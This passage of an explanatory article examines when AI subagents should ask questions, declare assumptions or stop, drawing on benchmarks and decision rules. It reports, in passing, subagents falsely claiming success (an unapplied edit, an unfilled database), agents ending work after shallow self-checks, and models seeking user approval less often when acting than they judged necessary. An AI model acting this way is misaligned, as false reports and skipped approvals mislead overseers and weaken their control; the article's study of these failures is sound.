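| GPTSwarm | 2.34 | 3.64 | 2.32 | 3.99 | 4.34 | 3.32 | 4.58 |
| AFlow | 2.35 | 4.06 | 2.28 | 4.24 | 4.27 | 3.44 | 4.65 |
| MaAS | 2.26 | 4.47 | 2.43 | 4.02 | 4.08 | 3.45 | 4.69 |
| MasRouter | 1.60 | 4.13 | 2.32 | 3.91 | 4.51 | 3.29 | 4.40 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 4.69% for AgentAsk, but that figure is GPT-5's average gain in MaAS. AgentAsk's average gains range from 3.29 to 3.45 points, and its largest gain on a single benchmark is 4.51 points.

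The abstract also puts added latency and cost below 10%. In the three frameworks with detailed results, AgentAsk did keep added cost below that, at 3.3% to 9.7%. But latency rose by 3% to 19%, and by more than 10% in 5 of the 15 combinations of framework and benchmark. Using GPT-5 as the clarifier added 21% to 40% to latency and 18% to 44% to cost.

The gains depend heavily on which small model is used. With Llama-3.2-3B in place of Qwen, the fully trained module raised scores by between 0.16 and 1.16 points. GPT-4o-mini, with no special training for the job, raised them by up to 2.06. In a repeat of the main test with different settings, AgentAsk slightly lowered one score, on school maths in MaAS. The paper's comparison with PPO, another training method, is also doubtful, because all 20 PPO scores match those of the systems without a clarifier to the second decimal.

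These benchmarks consist of short questions and small programs, and the task text usually contains everything the agents need. The book problem, for example, includes the words "the remainder". AgentAsk's question made an agent reread the problem, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the message rather than new information. The researchers didn't test a module that corrects messages without asking questions. In a long delegated project, the missing fact may be one that only the user or the orchestrator knows.

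### Does asking help in long tasks?

*LHAW* is a better test of missing facts. It removed details from office, programming and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. The table shows the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real programming problems.

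| Model | MCP-Atlas, without and with questions | Attempts in which it asked | SWE-Bench Pro, without and with questions | Attempts in which it asked |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% → 78% | 73% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 74% | 97% | 69% → 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% → 71% | 73% | 79% → 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% → 72% | 63% | 69% → 73% | 12% |
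| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 65% | 50% | 73% → 72% | 0% |

On MCP-Atlas, every model gained at least 21 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and no other model gained much. On the office tasks from *TheAgentCompany*, gains were 4 to 7 points, partly because the models often failed those tasks even with full instructions. The designers chose many of the missing details because agents failed without them, so gains would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

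Asking usually recovers only part of what complete instructions would provide. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the missing information at the start, and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. On programming tasks, the figures were 69.1% and 9.4%. Asking did help, since almost no task was solvable without it. But an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. Opus resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, and at that rate an agent would resolve all the gaps in a task with four of them only about 14% of the time, if the gaps were independent.

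### How long does an answer stay useful?

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured the effect of timing in more than 6,000 runs on 84 of the *LHAW* tasks. The researchers prevented agents from asking and instead inserted the missing information at fixed percentages of the number of steps that an agent with complete instructions needed. The table again shows success in at least one of three attempts.

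| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

A goal is what the agent should produce, and an input is the file or data it should use. In the tool-use tasks, an answer about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. An agent working towards the wrong goal has to redo nearly everything, but an agent missing a file name can often find the file by searching.

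According to the abstract, an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. The programming results contradict this, since even an answer at the 90% mark was much better than none. Some of these tasks were so short that all five answer times fell on the first step, which partly explains why timing seems to matter less there. Each row covers only 18 to 28 model-task pairs, so small differences mean little. *LHAW* counts the unclear reference in the limiter brief as missing context, and the study has too few examples of that kind to show when an answer would stop helping.

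Late answers also waste work. In the programming tasks, agents took up to 0.7 unnecessary steps when the answer came 10% of the way through, and up to 10.4 when it came 90% of the way through. When the researchers let three models decide whether to ask in 300 office sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more often did not guarantee success, as Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%).

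### A rule for when to ask

A subagent with an unclear brief usually has a default reading that it would follow if it didn't ask. Four quantities determine whether a question is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that the default reading is wrong
- r is the chance that an answer fixes the error
- L is the loss if the error remains
- c is the cost of asking, including the wait

Without a question, the expected loss is p × L. With a question, the system always pays c, and it still suffers the loss if the default was wrong and the answer didn't help. The expected total is then c + p × (1 − r) × L. Asking is cheaper when this total is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

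p × r × L > c

The numbers below are invented for illustration, with losses and costs in minutes of work.

| Decision | p | r | L | c | p × r × L | Worth asking? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Which limiter to use, if the orchestrator still has the user's remark | 40% | 90% | 60 | 5 | 21.6 | Yes |
| What to name a small function | 30% | 90% | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | No |
| Which limiter to use, if the orchestrator has lost the remark | 40% | 10% | 60 | 5 | 2.4 | No |
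| The same choice, but asking the user | 40% | 95% | 60 | 20 | 22.8 | Yes, narrowly |
| Whether to delete old sign-in records | 5% | 90% | 600 | 5 | 27.0 | Yes |

The third and fourth rows show why it matters whom the subagent asks. An orchestrator that has lost the remark can only guess, so it should pass the question on to the user. The last row shows that a question can be worth asking even when an error is unlikely, if the error would do a lot of damage.

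An answer also doesn't help if it wouldn't change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this into a benchmark called Ask2Decide, in which an agent makes plans and a person knows some of the relevant facts. A program that can calculate the best plan checks whether each question was worth asking. For the subagent with two limiters, asking how many addresses the attacker uses helps only if an answer could make it choose the other limiter.

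*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a similar rule for an agent that can hand its task to a stronger one. An agent that has finished its own work should hand over when (q − b) × L > γ, where q is the chance that the stronger agent is right, b is the chance that the current agent is right, and γ is the cost of the handover. Like p × r, q − b measures how much help raises the chance of success.

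Shaikh also shows that a simple rule of this kind, which compares asking now with never asking, leaves out the option of looking further before deciding. In a simulation, the simple rule handed over 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting for more evidence handed over 40% and got 96.0% right, at a lower total cost. That is a reason to open both limiter files before asking, if it takes only a moment.

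The hardest quantity to estimate is p, and better estimates of it would help more than a more elaborate rule. A subagent that is confident in a false belief will set p close to zero and, following the rule, won't ask. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases in the simulation look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), which has 156 scenarios, models judged whether a proposed action needed the user's approval and also carried out tasks themselves. Every model asked for approval less often when acting than it said approval was needed when judging. A developer who tests only a model's judgement would therefore overestimate how often it asks in practice.

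Training rewards can implicitly contain the same trade-off. *HiL-Bench* gave its model 0.3 points for a question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for an irrelevant one. Ignoring the separate reward for covering all the gaps, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold might suit a task in which a mistake wastes hours, but it would produce too many questions about function names.

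### How small risks add up

An error rate that seems acceptable for one subtask can be a serious problem for a whole project. If a project has 20 independent subtasks, each with a 5% chance of being misread, the chance that at least one is misread is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20).

Whether every subagent should ask a question depends on how much time an error would waste. Suppose 20 subagents each have an independent 5% chance of misreading their brief, and a question takes 5 minutes and prevents 90% of those errors. If each error wastes 60 minutes, asking takes 100 minutes and saves only 54 on average. But if even one error spoils the combined product and wastes 300 minutes, asking is worthwhile. Without questions, the chance of at least one error is 64%, so the expected loss is 192 minutes. With questions, that chance falls to about 10%, and the expected total is about 129 minutes, including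 the time spent asking. The estimated loss therefore has to include the damage to everything that depends on the subtask, which a subagent with only its own brief may be unable to judge.

Subtasks are also rarely independent. If the orchestrator misunderstood the user, it may put the same wrong assumption into all 20 briefs. The chance of at least one error is then lower than 64%, but a shared error affects every subtask. It is best for the orchestrator to ask the user one question before writing the briefs, because the answer can correct all of them.

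### What too many questions cost

*LHAW* lists three drawbacks of asking questions: the interruption, the wait, and a loss of trust when people receive too many. It tested how an agent responds to the risk of interrupting by varying what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user. One version said the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer. Another said the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

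| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average progress score |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Available, but working on other things | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Compared with the executive version, the first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, while the next 80 added only 2.3. Whether those 80 were worthwhile depends on the value of the task and of the user's time. A model judge flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

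Waiting for an answer can take longer than asking the question. If a question about the limiters had to wait 30 minutes for other subagents to finish, as it might have in Anthropic's early research system, c would rise from 5 to 30 in the first row of the earlier table, and asking would no longer be worthwhile. The same question is worth asking if the orchestrator can reply while the subagents are still working. When replies are slow, guessing can therefore be reasonable, even for a subagent that has noticed the ambiguity.

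Anthropic also reports that its early agents made errors such as "distracting each other with excessive updates". Too many questions could cause a similar problem, because an orchestrator has to read those too, and a long list of minor doubts could hide an important one.

When one person supervises several agents, every question can delay the answer to another. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, where each agent lacks one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, an agent can search old records for the requirement or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can also submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

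An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than one with nothing left to do, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. The best policy also lets an agent keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In one worked case, the option to withdraw lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the person answered more questions. A low number of questions therefore doesn't reliably indicate a well-designed system.

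Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that scores each task on its own can always identify which question the person should answer first. In their example, the answer to an urgent task is probably in the records, and the answer to a less urgent task probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, they should start with the less urgent question, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third.

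The method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest cost in a smaller test in which real models did purchasing tasks. The method assumes that every answer is correct, and it requires the probability that each search will succeed, which few developers could supply. An orchestrator could still apply the main lessons by collecting its subagents' questions, answering what it can, and sending the rest to the user, ordered by how much work they hold up.

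### Asking, declaring an assumption or stopping

Whether a subagent should declare an assumption instead of asking depends on three more quantities: the cost m of writing and reading the declaration, the chance d that the orchestrator spots the error in it, and the cost K of correcting the work at that point. The expected cost of a declared assumption is then:

m + p × (d × K + (1 − d) × L)

Suppose that in the limiter example, m is half a minute, d is 80%, and K is 15 minutes because the orchestrator can have the limiter replaced before anyone builds on it. The other numbers are unchanged. The table shows the expected time lost, in minutes.

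| Chance that the default is wrong | Silent assumption | Declared assumption | Question |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 6.0 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 24.0 | 10.1 | 7.4 |

With these invented numbers, declaring is the best option when p is between about 1.4% and 25%. Above 25%, the subagent should ask. Below 1.4%, the choice is too unlikely to matter for mentioning it to be worth the reader's time.

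The advantage of declaring depends on how carefully the orchestrator reads the report. If it notices only one error in five, the point at which asking becomes the better choice falls from 25% to 10%. The orchestrator also has to accept the report. In a search task described by Stojanovska and colleagues, a subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator thought the year was 2022 and concluded the subagent was wrong. An orchestrator that trusts its own memory over a subagent's findings could also dismiss a declared doubt.

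The work also has to be reversible. Replacing a limiter in a separate copy of the code is easy, but K rises with every later subtask that depends on the limiter. Once the sign-in page is live, the attacker can keep guessing passwords until somebody notices, and a correction can't undo a successful break-in. If a correction would come too late to reduce the loss, the only practical advantage of declaring the assumption over keeping quiet is that it leaves a record. In that case, the subagent should ask and wait for the answer whenever p is above about 9%.

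No published test in this area directly compares declaring assumptions with asking questions. In the closest one, the busy-executive version of *LHAW*, the agent had instructions to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, and it made less progress than when it asked more freely. But nobody read and corrected those assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about systems in which an orchestrator does.

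If the channel allows it, a subagent can ask a question and then continue with its default interpretation. It might write, "I'll install the per-address limiter unless you tell me otherwise, and I'll write the tests first." The tests for the sign-in page are useful whichever limiter the orchestrator chooses, so little work is wasted if the answer changes the plan.

When a subagent lacks access it needs, any substitute that doesn't meet the brief is almost certain to be wrong, so the subagent should finish whatever doesn't depend on that access, then stop and report the blocker. The report is worthwhile even if nobody can grant the access. For example, if the subagent was asked to check a sign-in page and couldn't, the report keeps the orchestrator from telling the user that the page is safe.

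## Can checking the work or using fewer agents replace asking?

Reporting protocols depend on the subagent to notice a problem and report it. A designer who doubts that it will can instead have another agent check the work, or stop splitting the job so that the agent doing the work also has the context.

### What checking did for ChatDev and AG2

Many multi-agent systems already include a reviewer, but Cemri and colleagues found that reviewers often checked only whether code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their prompts asked for thorough checks. ChatDev's reviewers passed an unusable chess program that had not been tested against the rules of chess.

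The researchers then tried two repairs on ChatDev. The first clarified the agents' roles. The agent playing the chief product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive too early, so the researchers changed the prompts to let only the senior agent end a conversation. They also told reviewers to look for edge cases specific to each task. The second was a review loop, in which the agents kept revising the program until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review or they reached a maximum number of rounds.

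In AG2, a student agent solved maths problems with an assistant that could run code. One fix gave them a clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer. The other fix replaced them with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and allowed only the verifier to end the conversation.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
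| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Redesigned workflow | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The large gains in the first column amount to three and five extra programs. The AG2 figures are more reliable because they average six runs on 200 problems. With GPT-4, the gain from adding a verifier was not statistically significant (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both repairs produced significant gains (p = 0.03), but the separate verifier did no better than an instruction to check.

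These models are old, and Cemri and colleagues don't consider the improvements substantial. The tasks mostly contained the facts the agents needed, so the repairs are evidence that checking catches mistakes, but not that it makes up for missing information.

### Rerunning a subagent's commands

An orchestrator can also check a subagent's claim by rerunning the command behind it. Asyncdot's *Orchestrating Claude Code Agents* (2026), a software company's account of its own practice, describes a coordinator that reruns the tests and reads the changed code instead of the subagent's description of it. It relies on each command's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Checks like these would have exposed the edit that HyperAgent's Editor never applied, and probably the database that one of Claude Fast's subagents claimed to have filled.

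Asyncdot gives no figures, and it found that automatic signals can also be false. Its launcher once typed an instruction into a command line where no agent was running and still reported success.

*Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) tested a system with a similar rule. A strong model leads, and the subagents use a small, cheap model. The lead's instructions for coding warn that reports can be wrong and tell it to check a fact before basing a fix on it. In search tasks, the software also looks up each quotation in the document that the subagent cited. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead, the system solved 29 of 50 long coding tasks, as many as GPT-6.1 Sol solved without the small model, and the cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol fell by two thirds. The system answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, also the same number as without the small model.

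Unreliable subagents evidently don't have to spoil the result. But the lead agent was also told to write the code itself, and Gu and Lin did not test the checking rule separately.

Checking that a quotation exists can't show that a subagent searched for the wrong thing. GPT-5 sent a subagent to find the date of a song instead of the book *The Night We Met*. The subagent could have quoted a genuine page about the song, and the software would have found the quotation.

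### What a checker can't see

A checker that can compare the work only with the brief will pass any misreading the brief allows. The per-address limiter, for example, would pass its tests and a review based on the same brief. The orchestrator has the user's remark about many addresses, so it could catch the error, but only if it checks the code against that remark.

Agents also tend to choose checks with the same blind spots as their work. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs and scored the programs with hidden tests. In all 17 runs they read of GPT-5.6 Sol working alone on hard tasks, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent was rebuilding a database tool, but its tests had never connected to a database.

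In longer runs with subagents, the researchers traced 15 cases in which an edit broke code that other features relied on. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own checks after the edit, but never with an input that the edited code now rejected. In a compiler for the language Solidity, one edit made the compiler reject any text string followed by a line break, which every import line contains. The 27 checks that followed all used one-line programs.

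Agents can check their work better when they have an independent standard to compare it with. In ProgramBench, one of the two benchmarks, they could run the original program and compare its output with their own. Adding one sentence that told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to explore the original thoroughly before writing code raised its score on hard tasks by an average of 6.7 points, at 50% more cost. Using subagents raised it by 8.8 points, at 275% more cost. The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks account for much of both averages. The added sentence did little for two newer models, perhaps because the newest already spent longer checking its work.

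The other benchmark, NL2Repo, supplies only a written specification. When the researchers told the agent to check every example in it, the agent's score fell on all four tasks they tried. More checking evidently helps little without something independent to check against.

A designer can also withhold the brief from the checker. Cognition, the company behind Devin, has a review agent that starts with only the changed code. Walden Yan, a co-founder, writes in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe. These are the company's figures for its own product, without a comparison group. Yan says the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, partly because the reviewer can then question things the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design.

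Such a reviewer might object that an attacker with many addresses could evade the sign-in page's limiter. The reviewer couldn't know whether this user faces such an attacker. The coding agent would have to weigh the objection against the user's instructions and, if they didn't settle it, ask. In that case, checking leads to the same question the subagent could have asked before writing the code.

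### Cognition's case against splitting the work

Ten months earlier, Yan (2025), in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, had argued for using fewer agents. In his example, a user wants a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The orchestrator then has to combine two parts that were both built on misunderstandings.

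Yan argues that copying the user's request into both briefs would not be enough, because a real request usually develops over a long conversation and the orchestrator may have gotten important details from its tools. He therefore recommends sharing full traces. Even then, subagents that work at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may have clashing styles. His default is a single agent that does everything in sequence, with another model to condense the history if it gets too long for the context window.

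The clashing styles are the hardest part of this argument to answer if you think subagents should ask more questions, because drawing a bird in a particular style doesn't look like a decision that needs approval. Each subagent would have to ask about every choice that might affect the other's work. A single agent chooses a style once and can see it when it draws the next object.

A single agent would also do better with the two limiters, because it would have the user's remark and both files in the same context window. On a long job, it could still lose the remark when the history is condensed, and Yan admits that condensing it well is hard.

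By April 2026, Yan had narrowed his objection, reporting that multi-agent systems worked when several agents contributed advice or reviews but only one made changes. Devin can now also manage other Devins, assigning them parts of a larger job. Cognition had to correct these managers because they gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well and wrote as if their subagents had the same information they did. The subagents also didn't message the manager by default. Cognition's return to delegation therefore made good reporting necessary again, and Yan lists three problems that remain open: how a weaker model learns when to escalate, how a subagent reports a discovery that should change the others' work, and how agents pass on context without overwhelming the receiver.

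### One agent or several on the same budget

The day after Yan's first post, Anthropic reported the best-known result in favour of subagents. On its internal test of research tasks, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

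The comparison did not control for token use. By Anthropic's figures, a multi-agent system typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also agrees with much of Yan's argument, since it considers multi-agent systems a poor fit for most coding and for other work with many dependencies.

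*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four team designs, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same limit on total steps.

| Task | Change in score compared with one agent, worst to best team design |
| :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
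| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate look-ups, such as company filings and news, but planning doesn't. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. One team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third had necessary work to do. The programming results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, but they are consistent with *CooperBench*, where pairs of agents did worse than one.

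Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason why a single agent should have the advantage. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Messages written from the full context can't contain more information about the answer than the context itself. In tests on questions that combine several facts, a single agent averaged 41.8% with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and the best of five team designs averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the difference almost disappeared (42.6% and 42.3%).

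The argument assumes that the agent makes full use of its context. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team working in sequence did better than one agent. The argument also doesn't cover subagents that fetch new documents, as Anthropic's do, because they add information that wasn't in the original context. For the same reason, using one agent can't replace asking the user. If the user never described the attack, neither a single agent nor a team can work it out from the context.

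In the most recent comparison, Lyu and colleagues tested a main agent on ProgramBench when it was allowed to use subagents and when it had to work alone. The three GPT models attempted 30 random tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten.

| Model | Hidden tests passed, one agent | Hidden tests passed, with subagents | Cost with subagents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times as much |
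| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times as much |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.7% | 95.5% | 3.1 times as much |

With the GPT models, the single agent matched or beat the team at equal cost. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the small gains from subagents are uncertain too. Subagents helped more on hard tasks. On one of three hard tasks that ran for many hours, the team finished clearly ahead even at equal cost.

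An extra case, building an interpreter for the programming language Lua, shows how splitting work among agents can fail. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two libraries needed access to the part of the core that tracks running functions, but no agent had the job of providing that access. This gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed. A subagent writing one of those two libraries could have reported the missing connection as a blocker. But the instructions for these long runs told the main agent that nobody would answer questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether reporting would have helped.

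### Which problems still need a question

Checking is most useful against an independent standard, such as an original program, a cited document or a test that somebody else wrote. A single agent, or at least a single writer, suits work whose parts depend on each other. Subagents suit wide searches, because the parts are separate and the orchestrator can check each answer against its source. Each remedy still leaves some problems unsolved, as the sign-in page example shows.

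| Problem | Checking the work | Using one agent | Is a question still needed? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The subagent claims success although the database refused the connection | Rerunning the test exposes the claim | The agent meets the same refusal | Yes, because somebody has to grant access |
| The user's remark about many addresses is missing from the brief | Works only if the checker has the remark | The agent has the remark | Usually not |
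| The user never said how the attack works | A reviewer may spot the risk but can't settle it | The agent lacks the fact too | Yes, to the user |
| Two subagents build parts that don't fit together | A test of the combined page may reveal it | One agent can see both parts | Only if the work stays split |

Using fewer agents helps most in the second row, although a better brief would also solve that problem without removing the subagent. In the first and third rows, a person has to supply the missing permission or fact.

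A single agent can ask the user directly, without an orchestrator to shorten or misread its question, but working alone doesn't help it notice that something is missing or decide to ask about it. The agents in *HiL-Bench* worked alone, and most of the early-2026 models left most of the gaps unresolved.
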